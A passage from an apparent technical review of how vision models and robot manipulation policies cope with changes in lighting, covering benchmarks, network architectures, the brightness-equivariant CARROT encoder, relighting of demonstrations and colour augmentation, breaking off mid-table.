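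Accuracy on distorted images like those in ImageNet-C may not predict well how models perform under other conditions. Taori and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between models' average accuracy on such images and their effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

Li and colleagues therefore designed six distortions that rarely occur on the web. They applied each at five strengths to 4,368 ImageNet pictures, grouped into 16 broad categories such as birds, bottles and chairs, which gave about 131,000 images. The new images were at a distance of about 70 from the web collection on an encoder-based measure, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C. The table shows the accuracy of a large model trained on two billion web images and then on ImageNet, before and after further training on the new distortions.

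| Distortion | Change to the picture | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers | Patches from other images cover parts of it | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Mosaic | Small pictures of similar colour replace its tiles | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | Bent line segments replace the image | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Geometric shapes | Overlapping shapes cover it | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Glitched | Segments and colour channels shift sideways | 69.8% | 96.8% |
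| Luminance checkerboard | Brightness alternates between squares of a grid | 88.2% | 97.8% |

The model scored 99.8% on the undistorted pictures, so the distortions lowered its score by a large amount. The scores after further training show that most of the distorted pictures still contained enough information for a correct answer. They also illustrate the original concern, because training on one distortion can raise a score by more than 40 points without making the model better at handling another.

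Li and colleagues also tested 19 people, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds and chose one of the 16 categories. The best of 58 vision models matched or beat the best person on most of the distortions. Models did much better than people on stickers, geometric shapes and the luminance checkerboard. Models and people performed similarly on the other three, although people beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. The models had rarely, if ever, seen images like these, so Li and colleagues conclude that the best ones have become better at handling unexpected input. This is good evidence of progress in recognition, though it compares the best of 58 models with the best of 19 people. The models also made different mistakes from people, so a person cannot easily predict when a model will fail.

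None of the six distortions is a lighting change. The checkerboard comes closest because it makes some areas brighter and others darker, but its edges form a regular grid. It does not move shading across a curved surface, add a highlight that depends on the camera's position or show an object in a mirror. The task also requires only an object's category, not its position, which a robot needs.

A model that learned from thousands of night-time photographs can be useful at night whether it generalises or has simply seen similar images, so the distinction may not matter to someone choosing a robot. It does matter when the robot encounters a combination of light, material and camera position that is rare on the web.

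### Vision-language models in robot scenes

*RoboStressBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 vision-language models with 7,183 questions about difficult images of robot workspaces and similar scenes. The models had to point to objects or draw boxes around them, judge where things were and what state they were in, and choose the next step of a task. Some images came from existing datasets, the web or the researchers' own cameras. The researchers made another 2,596 images by using image-editing models to add a difficulty, such as glare or a cluttered table.

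The best model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, answered 58.1% of the questions correctly. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of the smallest and largest models of three families on the images with difficult lighting or reflections. The number of parameters, in billions (B), is at the top.

| Kind of image | Qwen3-VL, 4B → 30B | Qwen3.5, 4B → 35B | InternVL3.5, 4B → 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposed throughout | 34.5 → 58.2 | 42.6 → 61.8 | 27.2 → 26.4 |
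| Overexposed in places | 57.7 → 64.5 | 66.4 → 71.0 | 59.5 → 55.8 |
| Too dark throughout | 38.4 → 50.3 | 45.9 → 55.3 | 34.2 → 28.2 |
| Too dark in places | 45.6 → 58.0 | 50.8 → 59.2 | 37.6 → 35.4 |
| Misleading reflections | 32.4 → 42.2 | 40.4 → 45.3 | 28.3 → 24.8 |
| All questions | 43.2 → 55.9 | 49.8 → 58.1 | 32.1 → 29.9 |

In the two Qwen families, the larger model did better on every kind of image. The gain was greatest, at 24 and 19 points, when the whole image was overexposed. It was only 10 and 5 points for misleading reflections, which remained the hardest of the five categories. No model answered more than 49.1% of the reflection questions correctly. In the InternVL3.5 family, the largest model did worse than the smallest on all five kinds of image. Each category has 319 to 575 examples, so chance could account for some of the smaller differences, but not for gains of around 20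 points.

The reflection and overexposure categories contain different questions, so these figures do not show that reflections are harder for a given scene. Wu and colleagues provide a better comparison by testing models on the same scenes before and after editing. Average accuracy fell from 51.0% to 35.5% for the Qwen3-VL models, from 53.5% to 36.8% for Qwen3.5 and from 64.3% to 40.1% for Qwen3.6. Qwen3.6, the newest family, was the most accurate in both conditions but also had the largest drop. The InternVL3.5 models hardly changed, but only because they started at 10.0%. The edits also included changes in material, viewpoint and layout, so this comparison does not measure the effect of lighting alone.

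The overall scores also depend heavily on how precisely a model draws boxes. About 61% of the questions ask for a location, and when the answer is a box, the main score requires the model's box and the correct one to share at least 95% of their combined area. GPT-5.5 met that standard for only 15.0% of the boxes but reached 50% overlap for 80.3%. It also scored 80.3% on multiple-choice questions about spatial relations, the highest of all 16 models, but only 46.2% overall. Its low overall score is therefore a poor measure of whether it understood the scenes.

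### More computation for each answer

Using many more parameters at each step made little difference between two Qwen models. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion at each step, while Qwen3.5-27B uses all 27 billion. They scored 58.1% and 58.0% overall, respectively. On the four kinds of difficult exposure, each model did better on some and worse on others, by at most five points.

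Longer reasoning is another way to use more computation, but RoboStressBench hardly tests it because Wu and colleagues limited every answer to 64 tokens, or a few dozen words. They did test StressDART, which prompts a model to identify what makes the image difficult, uses an image editor to correct the problem, and gives the model both versions. This raised Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy from 43.2% to 49.0%. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 49.7% without any editing.

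Evaluating StressDART also took about 150 hours of processing on graphics chips, whereas testing all 14 open models without it took about 48. Part of the improvement may be specific to the benchmark, because StressDART's image editor was one of the two that Wu and colleagues had used to create the difficult images. The editor may be better at undoing its own edits than at correcting a real photograph. An editor can also invent details that the camera did not record, and Wu and colleagues found that some correct answers became wrong when editing changed relevant parts of the image.

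A robot can use extra computation to gather new information instead. GPT-6 Astra did this in the mirror tests, where it could look again after each movement.

### Larger models with less stable features

Accuracy can stay steady while individual answers change. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) made small changes to images that left their meaning intact, such as shifting, rotating or cropping them, or adding text. For 37.6% of the images, at least one of these changes altered Qwen3-VL-2B's answer. Shifting the image made 694 correct answers wrong and 618 wrong answers correct, so comparing total accuracy would miss most of the instability.

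Wani and colleagues also measured how much the numbers inside each model changed. In the families they tested, larger models were more accurate, but their internal numbers changed at least as much as those of smaller models. The models often gave the same answer even when their internal numbers changed a lot.

This is only indirect evidence about lighting, because none of the changes altered the light. Adding text is also a special case, because the model partly followed what it read. Text that named an answer changed the model's choice in 19.2% of trials, compared with 6.4% for random characters. The internal changes could matter more for a robot than for a system that answers questions, because many vision-language-action models (VLAs) use a vision-language model's internal numbers to calculate movements. A change too small to alter a multiple-choice answer could still move a gripper by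 a centimetre, though Wani and colleagues did not test this.

### More rooms or more demonstrations

For robots, the difference between more images and more varied images becomes a choice about where to record demonstrations. Suppose that low sun falls across the work surface in 5% of homes. If a team records in k randomly chosen homes, the chance that none of them has this lighting is

(1 − 0.05)ᵏ

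With one home, the chance of recording no low sun is 95%. It falls to 36% with 20 homes and to 0.6% with 100. The number of demonstrations in each home does not affect this chance. A thousand demonstrations in one home would probably include none with low sun, while ten in each of 100 homes would include about 50 on average.

The calculation assumes that the light in each home stays the same. A team that cannot visit 100 homes could get some of the same variety by recording at different times of day and moving the lamps. The tabletop and the position of the windows would not change, so new rooms would still add variety. Extra demonstrations in a familiar room also help in other ways, such as covering more positions of the objects.

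The team should also avoid recording each task in a different room. If the robot folds shirts only in a sunny bedroom and stacks bowls only in a dim kitchen, the policy can learn to infer the task from the lighting, much as the classifier in *PUG* probably relied on backgrounds.

A model may lose the benefits of varied early training when it is later trained on a narrow set of examples. Fang and colleagues cite research in which effective robustness fell almost steadily as engineers fine-tuned a broadly trained model on a specific dataset. Something similar may have happened to OpenVLA when it was trained on the LIBERO tasks, although OpenVLA-OFT, which builds on the same pretrained model, performed much better under new lighting.

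## Whether a different architecture helps

A model's architecture is the plan of its calculations, which engineers fix before training sets the numbers used in them. Changing it could help in two ways. One type of network might learn more robust rules than another from the same images, or engineers could design a network whose output cannot change when the light changes in a particular way. Comparisons of network types have found no lasting advantage for any of them, but the second approach has made networks much more robust to changes in brightness.

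### Convolutional networks and transformers

A convolutional network, such as ResNet-50, slides small filters across an image and combines their outputs over many layers. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and processes each one using information from all the others, through an operation called self-attention. In early comparisons, transformers were more robust, but they were often larger than the convolutional networks and trained with a different method.

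Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, made the comparison fairer by training ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size, on ImageNet alone. Both reached about 77% accuracy. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult real photographs, DeiT-S scored 12.2% and ResNet-50 scored 3.2%. The best training method they found for ResNet-50 raised its score to 6.3%, and training it to imitate DeiT-S did not close the gap either. They concluded that self-attention was the main reason for DeiT-S's advantage.

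A year later, a team that included two of the same researchers found otherwise. In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) trained every network the same way. Their convolutional network, Robust-ResNet, borrows parts of the transformer's design other than self-attention. It cuts the image into patches at the start, uses larger filters and has fewer processing steps between the filters. The table shows results on four shifted versions of ImageNet.

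| Network | Distortions (error score, lower is better) | Altered textures | Artworks and other renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 51.2 | 9.9% | 39.2% | 27.7% |
| DeiT-S | 42.8 | 16.2% | 41.9% | 29.1% |
| Robust-ResNet | 42.3 | 18.6% | 45.9% | 33.0% |

A network can therefore match DeiT-S's robustness without self-attention. Wang and colleagues compared design options on these same tests, so Robust-ResNet's lead over the transformer may partly come from choosing the options that scored best on them.

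Both types of network also take shortcuts. In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) joined a handwritten digit to a photograph in each training image, so that either half was enough to predict the label. They then tested 13 networks of both types. Swapping the photographs at random hardly affected accuracy, but swapping the digits reduced it to about 50%, no better than guessing. Every network had learned the digit, which was the simpler cue, and ignored the photograph. A transformer trained on the factory lids described earlier would probably also learn to rely on brightness.

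Later studies disagree on whether transformers are more robust than convolutional networks. *Out of Distribution Performance of State of Art Vision Model* (2023) compared 58 models and found convolutional networks just as resilient as transformers when they had the same training. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that transformers did better among versions of CLIP trained on the same data, though they were also more accurate on undistorted images. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025), models trained only on ImageNet had to recognise objects from fragments of their outlines. Convolutional networks averaged 32.5% and transformers 31.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

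None of these comparisons tested reflections or a real object lit by a lamp in different positions. They give no reason to expect that replacing one type of network with the other will solve either problem.

### Frozen encoders in robot policies

All three encoders in the robot tests by Sharma and colleagues were transformers, yet the extra bulb harmed some policies far more than others. The encoders' earlier training evidently mattered more than the type of network.

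Sharma and colleagues froze the pretrained encoders and trained only the rest of the policy. Freezing could help with unfamiliar lighting because it prevents the encoder from learning new shortcuts from a few dozen demonstrations under the same lamps, although the rest of the policy can still learn them. In *When Pre-trained Visual Representations Fall Short*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025) tested seven ResNets and seven transformers as frozen encoders and found that policies often relied on irrelevant parts of the scene, such as the background. Adding a small trainable module that gives more weight to useful parts of the image made the policies more robust to changes in the scene.

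However, *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) reports that freezing DINOv2 lowered a policy's success rate on the ordinary LIBERO tasks from 97.0% to 77.2%. An encoder trained with the policy from random weights did about as well, at 78.1%. The frozen encoder kept too little of the detail needed to calculate movements. The experiment did not change the lighting, so it does not show whether new lighting would reduce the success rate less with a frozen encoder than with a trained one.

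Another option is to change how visual information reaches the rest of a vision-language-action model (VLA). *Look Before Acting* (2026) describes DeepVision-VLA, which strengthens the visual features used to choose actions. It kept near-perfect success rates under unfamiliar lighting, but the test covered only two tasks, picking up fruit and pouring a drink.

### Equivariance as a design

Convolutional networks already have one built-in guarantee. If an object moves ten pixels to the right, a filter's response to it also moves ten pixels to the right, because the same filter covers the whole image. Engineers call this equivariance: the features change in a known way when the input changes. Writing T for the change to the image and T′ for the matching change to the features,

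f(T(x)) = T′(f(x))

Invariance is the special case of equivariance in which transforming the input leaves the features unchanged, so f(T(x)) = f(x). A robot needs equivariance to position, because it must reach to a different place when the object moves. It usually needs invariance to brightness, because the correct movement stays the same when only the brightness changes.

Yang and colleagues built both properties into CARROT, a version of Diffusion Policy with a new image encoder. Its guarantee covers only uniform shifts in brightness, so it is consistent with the theorem that every useful measurement is affected by some change of lighting.

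### How CARROT handles a change in brightness

CARROT first describes each pixel by its hue, saturation and lightness, where lightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). It then makes eight copies of the image, raising the lightness by 0 in the first, 0.25 in the second, and so on up to 1.75 in the eighth. Values above 1 fold back, so 1.20 becomes 0.80, and values above 2 start again from 0. The copies therefore form a circle, because the next increase, 2.00, would reproduce the first copy.

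Suppose an image contains a block with a lightness of 0.70, a table at 0.40 and a gripper at 0.10. The image then darkens by 0.25. The table of values shows the lightness of each pixel in all eight copies.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block, original | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Block, darker | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
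| Table, original | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Table, darker | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Gripper, original | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Gripper, darker | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

For the block and the table, the darker image produces the same eight values as the original, shifted one place to the right. For the gripper, none of the eight new values occurs in the original row, because clipping raised its lightness from −0.15 to 0. A part of the gripper with a lightness of 0.20 would also have become 0, making the two indistinguishable in every later step.

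The remaining steps keep the order of the copies from affecting the result. CARROT applies the same filters to all eight copies, using

output for copy a = sum over all copies r of w(a − r) × copy r

The weight w is a small image filter that depends only on how far apart two copies are around the circle, so if the copies move one place, the outputs also move one place. The network then normalises its features by subtracting their average and dividing by their spread. It calculates both over all eight copies together, so their order makes no difference. Finally, CARROT takes the largest of the eight values for each feature at each position in the image, and this maximum is the same in any order.

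A robot needs the positions that a classifier could now discard, so CARROT turns each of 32 feature maps into a keypoint. A keypoint is the average image position, weighted towards the strongest responses. The rest of the policy receives only these positions and the robot's own state. Each camera has a separate encoder because the same lamp can change the brightness of two views by different amounts.

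When Yang and colleagues shifted images by exactly 0.25 without clipping, CARROT's keypoints moved by at most about 0.00005, on a scale where the image is 2 units wide. The ordinary policy's keypoints typically moved by 0.23, more than a tenth of the image's width. CARROT's keypoints did move when the shift fell between steps, and they moved most at the halfway point, 0.125.

Changing a real lamp's brightness shifts bright pixels more than dark ones, even if nothing clips. With a γ of 2.2, halving the light multiplies every encoded value by about 0.73. The block falls from 0.70 to 0.51, the table from 0.40 to 0.29 and the gripper from 0.10 to 0.07, so no single shift matches all three. Yang and colleagues prove that the change in CARROT's keypoints is at most a constant times the distance from the nearest exact shift. But that constant could be large, so only experiments can show how well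 CARROT handles real lighting.

### Simulated lighting changes

Yang and colleagues compared CARROT with standard Diffusion Policy on three groups of LIBERO tasks, training each policy three times. The two policies have almost the same number of parameters, and CARROT takes about 9% longer to calculate each set of movements.

| Test | Diffusion Policy | CARROT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scenes | 87.3% | 88.1% |
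| Images darkened by 0.25, with clipping | 44.3% | 78.8% |
| LIBERO-Plus lighting | 40.9% | 70.2% |
| LIBERO-Plus lighting, one policy for ten tasks | 19.3% | 63.9% |

Each policy in the first three rows learned a single task, while each policy in the last row learned all ten tasks in a group and received a written instruction. The ordinary and LIBERO-Plus tests used different starting positions, so the drops between them are only approximate, but the two policies within each row can be compared fairly.

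CARROT has an advantage under LIBERO-Plus lighting even though those changes include new shadows and light directions, which its design does not model. Across the 868 lighting variants, its keypoints moved by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.22 for Diffusion Policy. But steadier keypoints do not guarantee success. Brightening Diffusion Policy's input images reduced its keypoint movement almost as much, to 0.11, but raised its success rate only to 56.9%.

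Yang and colleagues also report results by type of lighting change. CARROT scored 70.1% on variants that changed the light's intensity, 69.8% for direction, 69.6% for highlight strength and 69.1% for shadows. Diffusion Policy scored about 40% on each. One variant can change several settings at once, so the categories overlap, which may be why the scores are so similar. The scores therefore don't isolate the effect of highlights or show that CARROT handles them as well as dimming.

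To find out which part of the design matters, Yang and colleagues tested simpler alternatives on the Spatial tasks under LIBERO-Plus lighting:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Standard Diffusion Policy | 28.0% |
| Eight copies used only after training | 42.1% |
| Standard policy trained on all eight copies | 57.1% |
| Eight copies processed separately, then combined | 62.3% |
| CARROT | 71.7% |

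The method in the fourth row has the same guarantee as CARROT, but its filters never combine information from different copies. It gained 34 points over the standard policy, compared with CARROT's 44. Yang and colleagues attribute CARROT's lead to its filters that work across copies. However, that lead is only 9 points, and results varied by about 5 or 6 points between training runs, so most of the benefit may come from the guarantee.

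On the same tasks, CARROT trained on 10 demonstrations did better under changed lighting than Diffusion Policy trained on 50. Giving Diffusion Policy more demonstrations under the original lighting barely improved its results under the new lighting.

### A real arm in reduced light

Yang and colleagues then tested the policies on a Franka arm with three tasks: putting a cherry in a bowl, putting a red beanbag in a tray while leaving a blue one outside, and wiping a red mark off a whiteboard while leaving a green one. The last two tasks depend on colour. The team ran 10 trials per task in each condition, and an evaluator who did not know which policy was running judged the results.

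They also tested DP3, which uses a point cloud instead of colour images. A point cloud is a set of positions in space, here 1,024, calculated from a depth camera's measurements. DP3-RGB adds a colour to each point. The table gives success rates under the usual overhead lights, then under dimmer lamps at the sides.

| Policy | Cherry | Beanbag | Whiteboard | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 90% → 20% | 90% → 30% | 80% → 20% | 87% → 23% |
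| CARROT | 90% → 70% | 90% → 80% | 80% → 70% | 87% → 73% |
| DP3 | 100% → 90% | 30% → 40% | 30% → 30% | 53% → 53% |
| DP3-RGB | 90% → 60% | 90% → 30% | 90% → 40% | 90% → 43% |

In reduced light, CARROT succeeded in 22 of 30 trials and Diffusion Policy in 7, a difference far too large to be explained by chance variation between trials. CARROT's drop from 26 successes to 22 could be due to chance. Yang and colleagues trained each policy only once per task for this test, so they could not measure how much the results vary between training runs.

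Diffusion Policy usually moved towards the correct object but failed to grasp it. For example, it lowered the gripper onto the cherry, then raised the gripper without picking up the cherry.

Yang and colleagues locked the cameras' exposure, gain and white balance in this test, whereas Cowling's cameras could adjust to the dim room. CARROT's advantage might therefore be smaller on a robot with automatic exposure. But a single reflection can make such a camera darken the rest of the frame, which is close to the kind of change CARROT handles.

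### Policies that see only shape

DP3 kept its overall success rate in reduced light because the depth measurements hardly changed. *FP3* (2025) also found DP3 stable when the lighting or the colours of objects changed, though DP3's success rate was limited even under familiar conditions.

But DP3 could not tell the red beanbag from the blue one, and it could not detect the marks on the whiteboard because they had no measurable thickness. It often grasped the wrong object cleanly and put it in the tray. DP3-RGB solved this under the usual lights but made the same mistakes in reduced light, so adding colour brought back the sensitivity to lighting.

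Coloured light caused smaller losses in another test. *Phase-Conditioned Affordance Fields for SE(3)-Equivariant Visuomotor Policies* (2026) compares three point-cloud policies, trained only under normal light, on six real-robot tasks. Under coloured light, average success fell from 67.0% to 59.8% for the paper's own policy, PAF, from 58.0% to 49.2% for SDP and from 52.3% to 40.3% for DP3. The coloured light didn't change the shapes, so these drops suggest the policies used the points' colours.

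None of these tests used mirrors or transparent objects, which mislead depth sensors and so are probably a weakness of point-cloud policies. *EquiForm* (2026) notes that real point clouds are often sparse and distorted by noise, even with ordinary materials. A point-cloud policy is therefore less sensitive to lamps but more dependent on materials that the depth sensor can measure.

### Coloured light and reflections

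CARROT does not model changes in the colour of light. Its designers could add copies with shifted hues, since the underlying mathematics allows it, but full invariance to hue would make red and blue beanbags look the same. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) found a similar trade-off in VLAs trained on images with altered colours, which coped better with new lighting but tended to ignore colour and did worse on tasks that depended on it. A robot that sorts by colour needs some estimate of the lamp's colour to tell a red block from a white one under a red lamp.

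Reflections are harder still, because they add content to an image. Suppose a block sits on a mirrored tabletop, which shows a slightly darker copy of it. CARROT's filters may respond to both, and because a keypoint is a weighted average, it could land between them. Making the whole image brighter or darker would not move that keypoint, so the policy would keep reaching for the same wrong place. A highlight that slides across a curved surface can also shift a keypoint away from the object's true position. Yang and colleagues did not test mirrors, so it is unknown how far reflections would move CARROT's keypoints.

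### Separating surface colour from shading

A model could instead try to undo the effect of light by splitting an image into albedo and shading, the two factors in Adelson and Pentland's equation. The albedo map should then stay the same under any lamp. Woo (2026), in *Albedo Drift*, tested this by running existing models on photographs of the same scenes under different lights and calculating

drift = change in the estimated albedo / change in the photographs

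after adjusting each image for its overall brightness. A correct method scores 0, and one that simply returns the photograph scores 1. On 30 real scenes, the learned models scored between 0.19 and 0.44, so roughly a fifth to two-fifths of the change in lighting remained in what should have been pure surface colour.

A low drift score does not prove that the albedo is right. A program that always returns a plain grey image has a drift of 0, and halving the contrast of an albedo map also halves its drift. Woo found this problem in practice after training models further to give the same albedo under different lights. Across 19 versions of the models and simple filters, those with lower drift tended to have larger errors against the true albedo (a rank correlation of −0.82). The extra training had mostly reduced the maps' contrast. After Woo adjusted all the maps to the same contrast, the correlation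 became positive (0.79), so lower drift went with smaller errors.

A robot policy that ignored its cameras would also be perfectly invariant to lighting, but it would perform poorly. CARROT does not have this problem, since it succeeds as often as the standard policy in ordinary scenes.

Some newer designs keep information about the light. *Bi-AQUA* (2025) presents a policy for controlling an underwater robot arm. The policy estimates the lighting from its images, without labels, and uses the estimate to adjust both its visual features and its actions. *Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation* (2026) proposes training a model to represent objects and lighting together. The idea is based on theories that people estimate the light source and compensate for it. In principle, such a model could compensate for a red lamp and still recognise red objects.

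The *RoboLight* dataset (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) can be used to test such designs on shiny objects. It contains recordings of a robot arm sorting three silver objects, one matte, one glossy and one metallic, from among matte black ones. The robot repeated the same movements at 140, 700 and 1,400 lux inside a curtained frame with eight lamps, so only the light changed. All eight lamps stayed on at every level, so the highlights changed in strength without any lamp moving. A separate task varies the direction of the light, but with dark objects.

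## Training on varied lighting and cleaning up the input

Developers can also keep a model's architecture and change the images it receives, either by training it on more kinds of lighting or by correcting each new image before the model processes it. The most direct way to vary the training data is to record demonstrations under many real lamps, but Jin and colleagues, who built the RoboLight dataset, describe dense coverage of lighting conditions as costly and often impractical. Many researchers therefore generate the variety artificially.

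### What each kind of artificial variety can produce

Colour augmentation trains a model on copies of its images with randomly changed brightness, contrast, saturation or hue. Hue is a colour's position on a circle, with red at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°. The method requires almost no extra work and can be used on any recorded demonstration, because changing the colours usually doesn't change the correct movement.

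Domain randomisation uses a simulator to render training scenes with randomly chosen lamps, textures and materials. Josh Tobin and colleagues described it in 2017 as a way to transfer neural networks from simulation to the real world. The variety is meant to make a real kitchen just one more variation for the model. A simulator stores the shape of every object, so it can move shadows and highlights correctly when the lamps move, but only if its renderer includes these effects. According to *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, LIBERO's default settings switch off shadows and reflections. Randomising the lamps under those settings would not expose a policy to either.

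In relighting, a program estimates the shapes and materials in a real recording, then renders the same movements under a different light. This keeps the real objects and actions and can add new shadows and highlights, but any error in the estimates carries over into the new images.

Colour augmentation cannot move a shadow because it applies one rule g to every pixel:

new value = g(old value)

Two points on a plain table might both have the value 0.5 until a new lamp leaves one unchanged and puts the other in shadow at 0.1. The rule gives both points the same new value, g(0.5), so it cannot darken only one of them. For the same reason, it cannot move a highlight to another part of an evenly coloured surface.

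Colour augmentation can help by making a model rely less on exact pixel values, but CARROT's built-in tolerance of brightness changes worked better in the comparison described earlier.

### Relighting robot demonstrations

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Physically-Based Lighting Generation for Robotic Manipulation*, developed a relighting method called RoLight. A neural network estimates each pixel's depth, surface tilt, albedo, roughness and metalness from the first frame of a demonstration. RoLight then renders the scene from these estimates, compares the result with the real frame and adjusts the estimates to reduce the difference.

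RoLight then needs an environment map, an image of the light arriving from every direction. The brightness of each point under the new light is

new brightness = sum over directions of (material's response × incoming light × cos θ)

where θ is again the light's angle from the surface normal. The material's response includes both diffuse and specular reflection. Finally, a video generator spreads the new lighting from the first frame to the rest of the recording. This saves a lot of time. Estimating the scene takes about 10 minutes, so processing six 61-frame episodes frame by frame would take 60 hours. With the video generator, producing six relit versions of an episode takes 12 minutes.

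The team tested RoLight on a seven-jointed arm with one fixed camera. The robot had to put a plastic pear on a plate or fit a square nut over a peg. For each task, they recorded 200 demonstrations under white light and trained four policies. One used only random cropping, and another added colour augmentation. The other two also trained on 60 relit episodes made from 10 of the demonstrations, one using RoLight and the other using IC-Light, an existing method that relights images to match a written description of the light.

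The six test conditions were a side light with strong shadows, a blue light on part of the scene, dim light, and intense red, green and blue light. The study comprised 1,000 trials, with 20 per task, policy and condition, including a comparison under the original light. The table shows how often each policy completed the task, averaged over the two tasks. The last row shows how often each policy at least reached the object.

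| Lighting | Cropping | Colour augmentation | IC-Light | RoLight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Blue on part of the scene | 0% | 0% | 0% | 32.5% |
| Dim | 52.5% | 27.5% | 0% | 60% |
| Red | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Green | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Blue | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.5% |
| All six, task completed | 9% | 5% | 0% | 20% |
| All six, object reached | 19% | 35% | 22% | 85% |

Jin and colleagues report that RoLight beat cropping by 38.75 points on average, colour augmentation by 33.13 and IC-Light by 41.88. These averages count reaching the object as much as completing the task. On completed tasks alone, RoLight led cropping by about 11 points. The cropping policy completed 72.5% of its trials under the original white light, so RoLight recovered only a small part of the performance lost under the new lighting.

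RoLight still led outside the dim condition, completing 24 of 200 trials while the other three policies completed none of their combined 600. The other policies often moved straight to the plate or peg without picking anything up. RoLight's policy usually found the object but then hovered above it with the gripper open.

Reflections may explain some of this hovering. The intense lamps produced strong reflections on the plastic pear and plate that were missing from the relit images. RoLight's environment maps had only 32 × 16 pixels, so each pixel covered about 11 degrees. This turns a small lamp into a broad, soft light, which weakens shadows and highlights. The material estimates matter too, since success on the nut task in dim light fell from 8 trials in 10 to none when the team replaced the roughness estimates with a constant.

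The comparison also favoured RoLight because its environment maps approximated the six test conditions, while cropping and colour augmentation used no information about them. The test lighting was new only in the sense that nobody had recorded demonstrations under it. The experiment shows that relighting can prepare a robot for a new workplace whose lighting is known in advance, but not that it makes a policy robust to arbitrary lighting.

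### Learning new light without forgetting the old

Training a finished policy further on relit images can make it perform worse in its original workplace. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) studied this in *RoHIL*, using a Franka arm that had learned by trial and error with a person stepping in to correct it. They relit each recording in four ways and kept the original actions.

After further training without safeguards, the policy successfully inserted a USB plug in 33% of trials under the original light and 57% under new light. Mixing in more of the original recordings raised these rates to 77% and 67%. When the team also penalised the policy for drifting from its earlier outputs, it succeeded in all 30 trials under each kind of light.

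With both safeguards, RoHIL succeeded in 83% to 100% of trials on four tasks under substantially changed lighting, compared with 13% to 50% for the original training method. These results are much better than RoLight's, but the robots, tasks and learning methods differ too much to show which relighting method is better. RoHIL's robot also had a wrist camera, while RoLight's policy used a single fixed camera.

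### Combining altered colours with estimated depth

In *Spatially Visual Perception for End-to-End Robotic Learning*, Davies, Yan and colleagues (2024) used their method, AugBlender, to strongly alter the colours of some images used to train a robot policy. They also gave the policy a depth map, which Depth Anything V2, a single-image depth model, calculated from the unaltered image. The policy could therefore learn to rely on depth when the colours were unreliable.

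Diffusion Policy was tested at ten exposure settings, from almost black to very bright, with 20 to 50 trials at each. The original demonstrations all used one setting. The table gives success rates averaged over the ten settings.

| Training | Stacking cups | Picking a small block | Picking a big block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23% | 43% | 47% |
| Demonstrations at varied exposures | 15% | 41% | 44% |
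| With depth | 26% | 72% | 78% |
| With AugBlender's altered colours | 40% | 68% | 66% |
| With both | 88% | 82% | 83% |

Cup stacking gained most from the combination. The robot had to stack three coloured cups in a set order, so depth alone was not enough.

Surprisingly, real demonstrations at varied exposures did not help. The policy trained on them failed every cup-stacking trial at two exposure settings within its training range, so it had probably not learned the task well at any setting. Davies and colleagues suggest that spreading a small dataset over many exposures left too few examples of each. They report better results with a larger mixed dataset, but give no success rates for it.

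Changing the exposure brightens or darkens the whole image, much as colour augmentation does, and leaves every shadow and highlight in place. The test therefore shows that the method works well for poorly exposed images, but gives little evidence of how it would handle a lamp in a new position.

### When a policy stops using colour

Strong colour augmentation makes it harder for a policy to learn colour words. If training turns a red block blue in some images and green in others, while the instruction still calls it red, the word no longer reliably matches the colour in the image. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* measured this effect in SmolVLA and π0.5, both vision-language-action models (VLAs). The augmentation shifted hue by up to 180° in either direction, so an object could take on any hue. It also varied saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness.

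Colour augmentation seemed to work very well in simulation. Under randomly chosen coloured spotlights, SmolVLA's success rate on LIBERO's Object tasks fell from 89.4% to 7.8% without augmentation, but stayed at about 90% with it. Colour augmentation can therefore protect a policy from the effects of a local light, even when the augmentation cannot imitate that light exactly.

A second test showed that this was because the augmented policy had learned to do without colour. With all colour removed from the images, the ordinary policy's success rate on the Object tasks fell to 10.0%, while the augmented policy scored 90.5%. LIBERO's tasks rarely require a robot to choose between objects that differ only in colour, so the benchmark had not revealed the problem.

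The researchers then tested a real SO-101 arm, which had to pick up a red or a blue ball, as instructed. They ran 80 trials per condition under normal light and under a coloured spotlight chosen to make the policy fail. A simpler task, with 40 trials per condition, had only one ball to move. The table also includes their proposed fix, ChromaGuard, which leaves hue unchanged but varies the other properties over the same wide ranges.

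| Policy and training | Choosing a ball, normal light | Choosing a ball, harmful light | Moving the only ball, harmful light |
|---|---|---|---|
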